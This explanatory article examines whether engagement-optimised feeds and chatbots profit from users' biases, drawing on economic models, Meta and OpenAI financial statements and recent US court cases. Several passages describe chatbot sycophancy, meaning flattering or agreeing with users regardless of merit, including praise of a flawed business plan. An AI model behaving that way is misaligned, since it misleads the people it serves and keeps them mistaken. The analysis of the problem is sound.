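# Do companies that optimise AI for engagement gain from keeping their users' biases?

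## What does it mean for a company to gain from its users' mistakes?

Companies that run social media feeds, video sites and chatbots can change these products from one day to the next and measure how people respond. A feed is a stream of posts or videos chosen and ordered by a recommender system, a program that predicts what each user will react to. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that answers in ordinary language. The companies often earn more when people use their products more, or at least keep coming back. Some of that use comes from predictable mistakes, such as watching for longer than one meant to or preferring an answer one agrees with to one that is right. If such mistakes increase use, and use brings in money, a company has some reason to leave them uncorrected. Economists and computer scientists disagree about how strong that reason is and whether companies act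 on it, as do the parties to court cases in the United States in 2026.

### Terms

Engagement is a measure of how much people use a product. On a feed it may be minutes watched, clicks or likes; with a chatbot it may be how many messages a person sends or whether they return the next day. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system to raise those numbers, whether or not anyone intends the side effects. Retention is the share of users still active after a given time, and churn is the share who leave.

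A bias is a systematic error in judgement or choice. The errors lean one way, so other people can predict them. A judgement or choice can be wrong because it departs from the truth or from what the person would choose on reflection. For example, someone who means to spend five minutes on a video app every evening but stays for forty is not doing what he would choose on reflection. If someone rates a chatbot's factually wrong answer highly because it takes his side in a quarrel, his judgement is biased by the standard of truth.

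Bounded rationality is a wider and more innocent thing: people decide with limited attention, time, memory and computing power. A user who reads the first ten posts and never reaches the four-hundredth is not making a mistake, and neither is one who asks a chatbot to summarise a long contract because he has a quarter of an hour. Such shortcuts become biases only where they fail in the same direction again and again, for instance if he always trusts the summary that sounds most confident. (Sorting ten thousand posts for somebody who can read ten is a real service, and a company that earns money by it need not be living off anyone's errors.)

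Users also differ in whether they foresee their own biases. A naive user doesn't, so he believes every evening that he will spend only five minutes on an app, or takes a chatbot's praise of his business plan at face value. A sophisticated user can guard against a bias because he expects it. He might delete the app before an exam, or ask the chatbot to criticise the plan without mentioning that it is his. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models this kind of foresight mathematically. In the model, the reflective side of a user with foresight commits in advance to a rule about what he will engage with, and the platform observes the rule and responds to it, whereas a myopic user decides item by item.

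The last two terms are revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests he wants, and considered preference, which is what he says he wants, or chooses, when he has time and information to reflect. A man may watch twelve clips of strangers shouting at each other, but tell a friend that he would like to see his cousins and his football club in his feed. He may pick the more flattering of two chatbot replies about his novel, then wish a month later that he had heard the ending was weak.

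Companies mostly have to infer what users want from how they behave. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or he may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl, and so doesn't know whether to refill it. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without this doubt.

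### How use becomes money

Whether a company gains from a user's mistake depends first on how it charges. Let *m* be the number of minutes one user spends on the product in a month and *c* the company's computing cost per minute. Let *a* be the advertising revenue per minute, *F* a fixed monthly fee and *r* a price per minute of use.

| Revenue model | Monthly profit from one user | Effect of one more minute |
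|---|---|---|
| Advertising | (*a* − *c*) × *m* | Adds *a* − *c* |
| Flat subscription | *F* − *c* × *m* | Costs *c*, unless it makes renewal likelier |
| Pay-per-use | (*r* − *c*) × *m* | Adds *r* − *c* |

The link between revenue and time spent is easiest to see in advertising. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, chief financial officer of the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, named two things that drive its revenue: delivering engaging experiences and making money from that engagement. Advertising brought in $58.1 billion of the quarter's $59.9 billion in revenue. The number of ads served rose 18 per cent on the year before, mainly because engagement and the number of users grew, and the average price per ad rose 6 per cent. Together, these increases roughly account for the 24 per cent growth in advertising revenue. Li also said a set of ranking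 changes raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7 per cent and had the largest quarterly revenue effect of any Facebook product launches in two years.

Still, *a* varies. Li said that in the second half of 2025, Facebook earned nearly four times as much from moving ads between users and sessions, to moments when people were more open to them, as from showing more ads. A minute that a user spends half asleep may be worth less than the average, so a company that loses a tenth of its minutes may lose less than a tenth of its revenue.

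A flat subscription works differently, because the fee stays the same however many messages the subscriber sends, while every message uses computing power. *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its most expensive consumer plan because subscribers used it more than expected. Extra minutes therefore cost the company money, and its incentive is to keep subscribers renewing. If a share *k* of subscribers leaves each month, the average subscription lasts 1/*k* months and earns about (*F* − *c* × *m*)/*k* in total. A bias helps the company if it lowers *k* by enough to cover the cost of any use it adds. A liking for agreement could do that without lengthening conversations, since a user who enjoys hearing that he is right may keep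 paying. The most profitable subscriber pays but rarely uses the service, so the mistake worth most to the company may be a person's overestimate of how much he will use it.

Under pay-per-use pricing, more use directly raises the company's profit, because each unit sells for more than it costs to provide. The usual example in AI is the API, an interface through which other firms' software sends requests to a model. The customer sees the bill grow with use and so has a reason to notice waste. But the customer is often a developer whose own app earns money from advertising or subscriptions, in which case the developer also has an incentive to keep the end user busy.

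One company can have all three models at once. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising beside subscriptions and usage-based APIs, and advertisers pay by the view or by the click, according to OpenAI's help page for them. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out a plan to put ads on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go tier, but not on the more expensive tiers. So two people may have the same conversation with the same chatbot, but a longer conversation brings in ad revenue from the user who sees ads, while it adds to the company's computing costs for the user who doesn't. OpenAI also lets free users refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day, which roughly indicates how much computing power it provides in return for their attention.

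Altman said at Harvard in October 2024 that ads "somewhat fundamentally misalign" the user's incentives with the company's. Tubefilter (2026) recalled the remark in January 2026, shortly before OpenAI began to test ads. The financial pull from ads is weak for now. By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and more than a billion people were using the product each week, which comes to at most a dollar per user per year. Meta earned about $16 in advertising revenue per daily user in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Even so, observers have begun to judge ChatGPT by how long people spend on it, as they would a social media feed. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* (2026) cited estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia that daily time per active user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between early March and mid-May,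 and treated the fall as a poor sign for a growing ad business. The same fall could be good for a product funded by flat fees.

### Four things a company can do with a bias

In an invented example, a man spends 60 minutes a day on a feed funded by advertising, but on reflection he would choose 35. If the company debiases him, by reducing his bias or making him aware of it, it stands to lose the other 25 minutes, a little over two fifths of his use. If he paid a flat fee instead, and went on paying it, the company would save the cost of those 25 minutes. This calculation leaves out any way he might make up for the loss, such as by staying a customer for longer.

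The company can exploit the bias by making a design choice that it benefits from because the bias exists. For example, it might start the next video before a user has decided to watch it, or its chatbot might end every reply by hinting at one more thing it could tell them. A rough test is whether the company would still want the feature if every user stopped exactly when they meant to. By that test, it is arguable whether autoplay exploits a bias, since some people like it while they cook.

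The company can also leave the bias uncorrected, even though it knows about the 25 minutes or could easily find out. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes a version of this for chatbots. A developer trains on user satisfaction, which is an imperfect stand-in for user benefit. It learns of a particular way in which the stand-in fails, but doesn't fix it because that would reduce engagement. In Lange's account, the developer has a problem of competence until it learns of the failure, after which it may have a problem of loyalty.

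Deepening a bias means making the user's error larger. Removing the feature would help to distinguish this from exploiting a bias he already has. Suppose that autoplay takes the man from 60 minutes to 70. If he drops back to 60 when the company switches it off, the feature was exploiting an existing weakness. If he stays at 70 and would still choose 35, the weakness has grown. Similarly, a chatbot has deepened a user's bias if it has told him for weeks that his theory is sound and he is now surer of it even with the program closed.

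The company can instead correct the bias. When the man's 35 minutes are up, the feed can notify him and stop. A chatbot can point out that his tax calculation is wrong, even though he seemed pleased with it. Some corrections only turn a naive user into a sophisticated one. The man still feels the same pull towards the next video, but he now knows about it and can put his phone in another room.

A similar list came up in court in February 2026. Mark Lanier, a lawyer for a young woman who says that Instagram and YouTube addicted her as a child, told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that one can help vulnerable people, ignore them or prey upon them. Zuckerberg agreed that a reasonable company does not prey upon them, according to *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Lanier's three options correspond to correcting, leaving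 and exploiting. He left out deepening, the one in which the company has made the vulnerability worse.

### Incentive, intention and effect

"The company gains from its users' mistakes" can mean that the company would earn less if users erred less. This is a claim about incentives, which one can examine with a revenue model and some numbers. It can also mean that people in the company know this and act on it. Testing that claim about intention and conduct requires documents, testimony or a record of design decisions. People often also take the phrase to mean that users end up worse off or more mistaken than they would otherwise have been. Only a comparison with life without the product, or with a different version of it, can settle this.

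A conflict of interest and harm to users can each occur without the other. Lange argues that a developer with a commercial interest in engagement and control over how the chatbot behaves has a conflict of interest whatever it intends and whether or not anyone suffers, much as a trustee who puts trust money into her own venture is in breach even if the venture does well. This is an ethical argument by analogy, and courts have not generally treated chatbot companies as trustees, but the distinction it rests on is sound. Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, and it can still make them worse off because it assumes that what they do shows what they want. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of the merits, and Lange notes that training on human ratings produces it under any revenue model because raters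 reward agreement. Evidence of harm or flattery therefore doesn't by itself show that the pursuit of profit caused it.

Company statements are mostly about intention. OpenAI's advertising principles say, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That may be true, but the company would still collect more from advertisers if people saw more ads. According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg conceded in a deposition for a New Mexico trial that time spent had been one of Meta's major engagement goals, but denied that the company was trying to make its products addictive. In Los Angeles he told the jury that Meta had deliberately moved away from goals about time and towards usefulness. Three weeks before that testimony, Li told investors that watch time on Instagram's short videos had risen more than 30 per cent in the United States. Reporting watch time to investors is different from setting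 it as a target for engineers, but it does suggest that Meta still had an incentive to increase it, even if it had dropped the goal.

Courts have so far ruled on the effects in particular cases. In its first-quarter report, Meta (2026) disclosed that the Los Angeles jury had awarded $6 million in damages, 70 per cent of it against Meta and the rest against YouTube, and that Meta intended to appeal. Meta had disputed that Instagram was a substantial cause of the plaintiff's mental health struggles, but not that she had them. We can't tell from a verdict about one young woman how many of an ordinary user's 60 minutes are a mistake.

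### Why heavy use is ambiguous

The claim is contested mainly because people also use good things a lot. Zuckerberg told the jury of his "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable to them, which seems right for most products. People watch more when a recommender finds them better videos, and they bring more problems to a chatbot that solves them. The man in the example would still keep 35 of his minutes.

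Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each item, the reflective self still wants to go on with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough and gets nothing more from staying. But with probability *p* the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If *p* is zero, longer sessions mean a higher *q* and a happier user, and Zuckerberg's stated assumption holds. If *p* is above zero, the user stays for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items after he has had enough, which is one item when *p* is 0.5 and nine when it is 0.9. A company that sees sessions lengthen cannot tell from their length alone whether *q* or *p* has gone up.

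Meta's executives add that exploiting people would be bad business anyway. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that profiting from decisions that are poor for people's well-being is not good for the company in the long run. Meta's quarterly report partly supports him, warning that people may leave or use the products less if they don't find them useful, reliable and trustworthy. But it also lists as a risk decisions to favour long-term projects over near-term growth and engagement. Stonelake, a former employee who has sued Meta for discrimination and retaliation, told Tech Policy Press that people inside the company often talked about maximising time spent and how many times a day people open the app. She said that reducing time spent inherently conflicts with raising revenue in a business that depends on attention. Neither she nor Mosseri, who works for Meta, is a neutral witness.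 They could also both be right, she about the short run and he about the long run. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that users who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the ones who had been using them most.

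## Why would a company leave a user's mistake uncorrected?

Mosseri was talking about the long run, but economists have argued that a company profiting from its customers' mistakes should lose out sooner, because a rival can point out the mistakes, offer a fairer deal and take the customers. Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that equipment makers had this kind of incentive to tell buyers about overpriced parts and supplies. In 2006 Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, worked out when the argument fails. It can fail even if advertising is free and competition has driven profits to zero.

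### The hidden add-on

They study cheap products with expensive extras, such as printers and their ink. They cite a finding that only 3 per cent of printer owners claim to know the cost of printing when they buy the machine. If every buyer were rational, a company would gain nothing by hiding that cost, because buyers would assume that a hidden price is high. So the argument holds only if some buyers don't think about the extra at all when they choose a product.

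Suppose a company sells a product that costs 100 to supply, along with an optional extra that costs nothing to supply. It charges 20 for the extra, the most it can ask before customers complain or leave. Three quarters of buyers are naive and pay the 20. The other quarter are sophisticated, so they foresee the charge and avoid it through effort they would pay 5 to be spared. (In Gabaix and Laibson's example, hotel guests bring a mobile phone to avoid using the one in the room.) The extra brings in an average of 15 per buyer, so competition pushes the price of the product down to 85, where companies just break even.

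| | Price of product | Extra | Effort | Total cost to buyer | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer | 85 | 20 | 0 | 105 | +5 |
| Sophisticated buyer | 85 | 0 | 5 | 90 | −15 |
| Any buyer from an honest rival | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Now suppose the honest rival advertises, warning everyone about the hidden charge and offering the product for 100 with the extra included. A naive buyer who understands the warning learns that he has been paying 105, but he also learns how to get the same thing for 90. He stays with the incumbent and avoids the extra. The rival wins no customers, and the incumbent earns 20 less from him. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. An educated customer is worth less to every company in the market, so no company has a reason to educate him. The incumbent can't get rid of its sophisticated customers either, since a higher price for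 the product would drive the naive ones away too.

The result depends on the share of buyers who are naive, *n*. The product sells for 100 − 20*n*, and a sophisticated buyer's total is 105 − 20*n*, counting the effort of avoiding the extra as 5. That total is below the honest price of 100 only if *n* is greater than one quarter. The same threshold applies to the company's choice of price for the extra. Charging 20 earns it 20*n* per customer, because only naive buyers pay, while charging 5 earns it 5 from everyone, because even sophisticated buyers would rather pay that than make the effort. Below one quarter, hiding the charge is no longer worthwhile, and the product sells openly for 95 with the extra at 5. Above one quarter, hiding is stable, though Gabaix and Laibson find that an open market can also be stable if advertising would reach enough of the naive buyers.

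Partial education can make matters worse for the people it misses. If the naive share falls from three quarters to a half, the price of the product rises to 90, and those who are still naive pay 110. More effort goes to waste as well, since more people now spend 5 each on dodging something that costs nothing to provide. (Buyers do learn with time. Bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have held an account, but new customers and new kinds of fee keep arriving.)

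### When the hidden charge is time

On a free feed, the equivalent of a hidden charge is the extra time users spend watching. The man in the earlier example watches for 60 minutes when he would choose 35, and the company sells the other 25 to advertisers. If it has to compete for users, it may spend that money on better recommendations, faster video or more storage. A sophisticated user can set a timer and still benefit from these improvements, which are partly funded by other people's extra viewing. A rival that stopped all users at the time they would choose would have less to spend on its product. The users it had educated might then do best to return to the better-funded feed and set a timer, just as the printer buyer keeps the cheap printer and avoids the ink.

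The parallel with printers is weakened by the size of the losses. A naive printer buyer loses 20 and the company gains 20, whereas a user can lose far more from a wasted minute than the platform earns from it. Meta's $16 of advertising revenue per daily user in a quarter comes to about 18 cents a day. If that revenue came from 60 minutes of use, the 25 unwanted minutes would earn about 7 cents. If three quarters of users were naive, the company would have between 5 and 6 cents a day to spend on quality for each user. Someone who has to resist autoplay every evening may well value avoiding that effort at more than this, and would then prefer the honest rival. The rival would also gain from serving him, because he still watches advertisements for his 35 minutes, whereas any company loses money on a sophisticated printer buyer.

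Size has the opposite effect, because most improvements to software reach every user at once. Five cents a day from each of 100 million people funds $5 million a day of improvements that all of them share. A small entrant can't match this, however honest it is. The curse of debiasing can therefore hold for a large feed, but more because of scale than because naive users subsidise sophisticated ones. It also requires the company to spend the money on quality. A printer maker under competitive pressure has to cut its price, but a feed is already free, and if rivals are weak the company can keep the 7 cents.

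The company still has no reason to correct the man's bias itself, but it is less protected than a printer maker against a rival that corrects him first.

With a flattering chatbot, the same outcome needs no subsidy. A user who knows that the chatbot flatters can add a sentence asking for criticism, so he has little reason to switch to a blunter rival. Users who don't know may prefer the flattering chatbot.

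### More profit per naive customer, or more naive customers

Gabaix and Laibson's main model takes the number of naive consumers as given. In *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, Balzer and Young (2026) let that number depend on how badly companies treat naive consumers. They define the depth of exploitation as the loss a naive consumer could have avoided by being sophisticated, and its reach as the share of consumers who stay naive. A company that increases the depth earns more from each naive consumer, but it also gives people more reason to examine what they are signing.

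One of their numerical examples can be illustrated with a gym. A full course of visits is worth $100 to a member on reflection and costs the gym $50 to provide, but on the day he sees no value in going. A sophisticated member knows this and takes a contract that commits him to every visit, and a monopolist charges him the full $100 for it. A naive member also pays $100, expecting to go every time. If his contract leads him to skip two fifths of the visits, he loses $40 and the gym saves $20. Members differ in how much effort they would need to realise that they won't keep to their plans, from none to $100 worth, and each makes the effort if it is worth less than the loss it would prevent. With the example's distribution of effort, 100 members respond as follows.

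| Loss to each naive member | Members who stay naive | Extra profit from each | Total extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 94 | $10 | $941 |
| $40 | 69 | $20 | $1,385 |
| $60 | 31 | $30 | $923 |
| $80 | 6 | $40 | $235 |
| $100 | 0 | $50 | $0 |

If the number of naive members were fixed, the gym would take the whole $100 and the naive would never turn up. But more members see through the contract as the loss grows, so the gym profits most when each naive member loses about $40. In general, the monopolist chooses the depth of exploitation *x* that maximises [1 − *F*(*x*)] × [*x* − *L*(*x*)]. Here *F*(*x*) is the share of people for whom seeing through the contract costs less than *x*, and *L*(*x*) is the value the company destroys to exploit people to that depth. For the gym, *L*(*x*) is *x*/2, because a skipped visit would have been worth twice what it cost. Even members who would never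 see through the contract benefit, because the gym holds back to keep others from doing so.

Still, the company always exploits naive customers at least a little, because it would otherwise earn nothing extra from them and a small loss alerts hardly anyone. At $20, six members in a hundred see through the contract. A feed could do the equivalent by taking a few more minutes an evening, well short of the point at which people delete the app. Balzer and Young cite a study of payday loans, where mistakes are expensive, which found that only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow again. They also cite evidence that people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer value because each charge is small. A feed takes a user's time in small amounts, so it is probably more like a subscription than a payday loan.

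In this model, competition can make exploitation worse. When several gyms compete, a sophisticated member pays $50 for the full course, which is what it costs the gym to provide, and is $50 better off. The gyms compete for naive members by offering whatever looks best to someone who expects to go every time. Such a member ends up never going and paying nothing. The gap between the two is now $50, up from about $40. No gym can narrow it, because a contract that treated naive members better would look worse to them, and they would go elsewhere. Only 50 members in 100 now stay naive, because people take more trouble to protect themselves when they have more to lose. A regulator might wrongly conclude that competition had taught them to choose better.

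Here the average member still gains about $8 under competition, counting the trouble they take, but loses about $36 under monopoly. Balzer and Young show that consumers as a whole can lose from competition when the extra trouble outweighs what they save on price. They think this is more likely for goods that people consume too much of, such as gambling, than for goods that people neglect, such as fitness. A feed that people watch for longer than they mean to is also a good they consume too much of.

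Consumer education can backfire too. Suppose a course makes it easier to see through the gym's contract, but helps only people who would have found it fairly easy anyway. Those people would have noticed if the gym had become greedier. Once they leave the naive group, the people who remain are slow to react, so the gym raises the loss it imposes on them from about $40 to $50. The average member's total loss, including the effort of seeing through the contract, rises from $36.10 to $37.50. Education that most helps the people who find it hardest leads the gym to lower the loss instead. The gym may lower it so much that fewer people bother to become sophisticated, so the number of sophisticated consumers is a poor measure of whether the education worked.

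Protection that arrives later, such as a cooling-off period, gives people less reason to be careful at the start. In one of Balzer and Young's examples, consumers become worse off as this protection gets stronger, up to the point where it protects a little over half of those who took no care. Reminders and defaults, which remove the temptation itself for some customers, can also backfire because they reduce the profit from keeping the rest naive, and that profit was the company's reason for restraint. In another example, the depth of exploitation jumps from 0.35 to 0.5 when the share of people helped passes 37 per cent. The numbers in these examples were chosen to show that a policy can fail, so we can't infer from them how often real policies do.

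The model's weak point is its assumption that people correctly weigh the harm from a mistake they don't know they are making. Balzer and Young acknowledge this tension and reply that people can know they are prone to such errors in general, or that experience and advice may have the same effect over time. That is plausible for someone who has lost many evenings to his phone, but less so for someone who has never suspected that his chatbot flatters him. A company risks little by leaving that second user's mistake uncorrected.

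### Wasted time without any mistake

A user may gain nothing from a platform even if he makes no mistakes. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models a user who draws the correct conclusion from everything he reads, knows how the platform chooses what to show him and can leave whenever he likes. His only limitation is how much information he can absorb per hour. The platform tries to get as much of his attention as it can.

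Suppose a user has to choose between two options that look equally good. He gains 1 if he picks the right one and loses 1 if he picks the wrong one, so his expected gain without more information is 0. He also loses 2 for each unit of time he waits. Because he can take in only so much information at a time, the platform can show him either frequent useful items with a little information each or rare ones with a lot. He decides as soon as he sees the first useful item.

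| Who benefits from the policy | Chance of choosing rightly | Average wait | Value of the choice | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the user | 73.1% | 7 minutes | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Better for the platform | 91.6% | 24 minutes | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Best for the platform | 92.4% | 25 minutes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

The first two policies are Hébert and Zhong's, and the third extends their calculation to the point where the user has nothing left to gain. He chooses better than he would have on his own terms, but the time he spends waiting cancels the whole benefit. He stays because, until the useful item arrives, he learns nothing and the next minute is worth as much to him as the first. Hébert and Zhong's general theorem covers far more complicated decisions and ways of releasing information. It shows that the platform's best policy leaves the user no better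 off than if he had decided with no information, and with more extreme beliefs than he would have chosen to acquire.

So bounded rationality is enough, without any bias, and even the limit on capacity is not essential. In an extension, the user can absorb everything at once, and the platform maximises the time he spends on it. It holds back the whole truth and releases it at a random moment, after half an hour on average in the example. His net gain is again 0. The platform's power comes from controlling the flow of information, because the user would leave if it answered him straight away.

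Hébert and Zhong assume that the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and can arrange the flow of information however it likes. The second assumption matters a great deal. If the platform can change the user's mind only a little at a time, and there are only two possibilities to tell apart, it can't do better than the policy he would have picked himself, and he keeps the whole gain. They also leave out rival platforms, one of which might offer him the 7-minute version.

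The result also bears on the exchange rate between time and money. If the user could pay in money, the platform would give him the policy that is best for him, because he would pay most for it. When the platform collects attention instead, it has a reason to waste his time by delivering information slowly, even if it corrects every user's biases.

### When the buyer prefers to stay biased

In the cases so far, the company wants to preserve the user's bias, and the user would be better off without it. Balzer and Young (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Perception*, give a case where the company wants to remove the bias and the user is better off keeping it. A seller has a product that costs nothing to supply, and its value to a buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If buyers always think carefully, the seller charges 1/2 and half of them buy. On average, the seller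 earns 1/4 per potential buyer, and each potential buyer gains 1/8.

The model also includes hype. With probability *h*, a buyer who doesn't stop to think falls for the hype and buys the product whatever it is worth to him. If buyers could never stop to think, the seller would want as much hype as possible and buyers would want none. At full hype, the seller would charge 1 for something worth 1/2 on average.

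But suppose that a buyer can think carefully at a small cost. Doing so saves him from buying things that are worth less to him than the price *p*, and the average saving is ½*hp*². The more hype there is, the lower the seller must set the price to keep him from thinking carefully. If thinking costs 1/32, the seller can charge at most 1/4 at full hype (*h* = 1), because ½ × (1/4)² = 1/32. Everyone buys at that price, so the seller earns 1/4, as before, and buyers gain 1/4 on average, twice what they gained when they were careful.

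If the seller then reduces the hype to *h* = 1/4, it can raise the price to 1/2 without making it worthwhile for buyers to think carefully. Debiasing its customers in this way raises its revenue to 5/16, mostly at their expense, as their average gain falls to 3/32. Balzer and Young find that whenever thinking costs less than 9/128, buyers would prefer more hype than the seller would. Above that cost, the usual conflict returns and buyers want no hype at all. They warn that a seller who helps customers resist hype, for instance with a generous returns policy, may be doing it for profit.

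The reversal depends on a price that can fall and a product that is worth something to everyone and costs nothing to supply, so that each extra sale creates a gain for the company and the customer to share. A free feed has no price to cut, and 25 minutes that a man regrets spending on it are not a gain he and the company can share. A paid app or chatbot plan meets these conditions better. A company that helps its customers judge such a plan realistically may be preparing to charge them more for it.

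## Does it pay more to keep users as they are or to change them?

In most of the models so far, users already have their biases and the company decides what to do about them. But a feed or a chatbot may deal with the same person every day for years, long enough to change what they like or how regular their habits are. The argument that a company gains more by leaving users as they are comes mainly from economics, where a company can profit from an error that lasts. Machine learning is the main source of the opposite argument, because some researchers there worry that changing how people behave may be easier for a system than learning how they behave already.

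### An error that lasts

Some products look better than they are, and a platform with data on millions of customers can often tell which ones. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models what a platform does with that knowledge. An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), gives the full equations.

Each product has a quality *θ*, which is 1 if the product is good and 0 if it is worthless. The user learns which it is by using it. Only a worthless product gives him bad news, on average *γ* times a month, so he knows it is worthless as soon as he gets any. But a worthless product may start out glossy, which means that it gives no bad news for a while. It might look attractive at first, or its drawbacks might only appear later. The gloss wears off at a monthly rate *ρ*, so it lasts 1/*ρ* months on average.

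As long as nothing goes wrong, the user becomes more confident. His estimate *μ* of the chance that the product is good rises according to

d*μ*/d*t* = *γμ*(1 − *μ*)(1 − *λ*),

where *λ* is the chance that the product would still be glossy if it were bad. When *λ* is high he learns slowly, because a bad product would probably have given him no trouble either. He revises *λ* as well, according to d*λ*/d*t* = *λ*[(1 − *λ*)*γ* − *ρ*]. The platform charges him exactly *μ*, the most he will pay, so it earns *μ* and he gains *θ* − *μ*.

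If the platform had no extra knowledge, the user would break even on average, because the price is a correct estimate of what the product is worth. But the platform can learn from its data on similar users which products are glossy at the start. The user's only error is not allowing for this, so he never asks why the platform is offering him one product rather than another.

Suppose the platform has two products, one glossy and one not. The user thinks that each is equally likely to be good or bad, and that half of all bad products start out glossy. Once there is no gloss to hide it, bad news takes a month on average to arrive. The platform knows that the glossy product is bad and that the other has a two-thirds chance of being good.

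| | Gloss never fades | Gloss fades at once |
|---|---|---|
| Price while there is no bad news | Rises from 0.50 to 0.67 | Rises from 0.50 towards 1 |
| Glossy product | Never disappoints the user | Disappoints him after a month on average |
| Product the platform offers first | Glossy | Not glossy |
| User's average gain per month at the start | −0.50 | +0.17 |

If the gloss never fades, the user keeps paying for something worthless and never finds out. The platform can charge him no more than 0.67, because he allows for the chance that a product is glossy. It could have charged the same for the other product, but with a one-in-three chance that he would be disappointed and start again on the glossy one at 0.50. Avoiding that risk gains the platform only about 0.03 in total, less than the user loses in two days. If the gloss fades at once, the user soon rejects the glossy product, so the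 platform does better by starting him on the other one. He then pays 0.50 for something worth 0.67 on average.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. However fast users learn and however impatient the platform is, the platform's knowledge makes both sides better off if gloss fades quickly enough. If it fades slowly enough, the platform gains, but the user loses more than the platform gains. When gloss lasts and the user's first impressions of the products are similar, adding products to an already large range raises profits and leaves the user worse off. A larger range is more likely to include a glossy product. In the example, each product has a one in four chance of being glossy, so the chance of having at least one glossy product is 44 per cent with two products and 94 per cent with ten.

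Acemoglu and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which a fully rational user takes any offer, other than the product he already rates highest, as a sign of manipulation. His suspicion stops the platform from using its knowledge to mislead him, but also from using it to help him.

The platform in the model exploits a lasting error but doesn't choose how long it lasts, because the duration of gloss is an assumption. A platform might not want to prolong it. In the example, the price can't rise above 0.67 if gloss never fades. If gloss fades at once, a platform with plenty of products will soon find a good one and can eventually charge nearly 1 for it. Lasting gloss makes deception more profitable than honesty, but a patient platform could earn more in a market where nobody stayed deceived for long. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether a platform would try to slow its users' learning.

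The Brookings Institution's summary of the work, also called *A model of behavioral manipulation*, treats gloss that fades quickly as equivalent to users quickly discovering and correcting their mistake. With a flattering chatbot, that correction is probably slow. A man whose business plan it praised may not realise the praise was wrong until the business fails years later, if he ever connects the two. The model fits the video app less well because it is about mistaken beliefs. Someone may know the next morning that he watched for too long and still do it again that evening.

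### Changing what people will pay for

Gloss misleads a user about a product without changing his tastes, but persuasion can change them. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) study advertising that changes how much particular people value a product before a monopolist sets the price. Whoever designs the advertising bears its cost.

An invented example shows why advertising can leave users better or worse off. A man values an app at $10 a month and a woman values it at $23. The app costs nothing to supply, and advertising can add a total of $4 to their valuations. Without advertising, the company charges $23 and sells only to the woman. If it aims all its advertising at the man, it can charge them both $14 and earn $28. He pays $4 more than the app was originally worth to him, but she saves $9. If the company instead split the advertising equally, it would charge $25 and still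 sell only to the woman, who would pay $2 more than without advertising.

Now suppose that she values the app at $25. The company does best to aim all its advertising at her, charge $29 and give up on selling to him. She loses $4, twice what she would have lost from equal advertising. Dai and Koh find that flexible targeting can substantially harm or benefit consumers compared with uniform advertising, so a company's power to change people's tastes doesn't by itself mean they will be worse off.

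### Learning and steering

Recommender systems can change people without any plan to persuade them. If a system puts a video at the top of someone's screen because it predicts he will like it, he is more likely to watch it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) review research on predictions that affect what they predict. They distinguish between learning, where a system becomes more accurate by better fitting people's present behaviour, and steering, where it becomes more accurate because their behaviour moves towards something easier to predict.

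Let *g* be the model in use now and *f* its replacement. Write *D*(*g*) for how people behave under the old model and *D*(*f*) for how they behave under the new one. If *R*(*f*, *D*) is the average error of *f* on behaviour *D*, then

*R*(*f*, *D*(*f*)) = *R*(*f*, *D*(*g*)) + [*R*(*f*, *D*(*f*)) − *R*(*f*, *D*(*g*))].

The left-hand side is the error the company will see after it launches the new model. The first term on the right is how badly the model fits people as they are, and the bracket is the effect of steering them. For example, a user picks football videos 60 per cent of the time and cooking videos the rest. A model that always predicts football is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the app then fills the top of his screen with football, he may come to pick it 90 per cent of the time, and the error falls to 10 per cent even though the company understands him no better than before.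 In the equation, 10 = 40 − 30.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Companies routinely retrain their models on recent data, and each retraining reduces only the first term, since it takes the latest behaviour as given. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that under certain mathematical conditions, mainly that behaviour doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model, this process settles on a model that is the best one for the behaviour it has produced. Once the user picks football 90 per cent of the time, football is the best prediction for the new data too.

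That point need not be the most profitable one. Perhaps the same user would have picked cooking 95 per cent of the time if the app had pushed cooking, but the data can't reveal this because the app never tried it. A company can therefore steer people by accident just by retraining, but it would have to experiment to find the most useful direction. (Researchers call a platform's capacity to steer people its performative power.)

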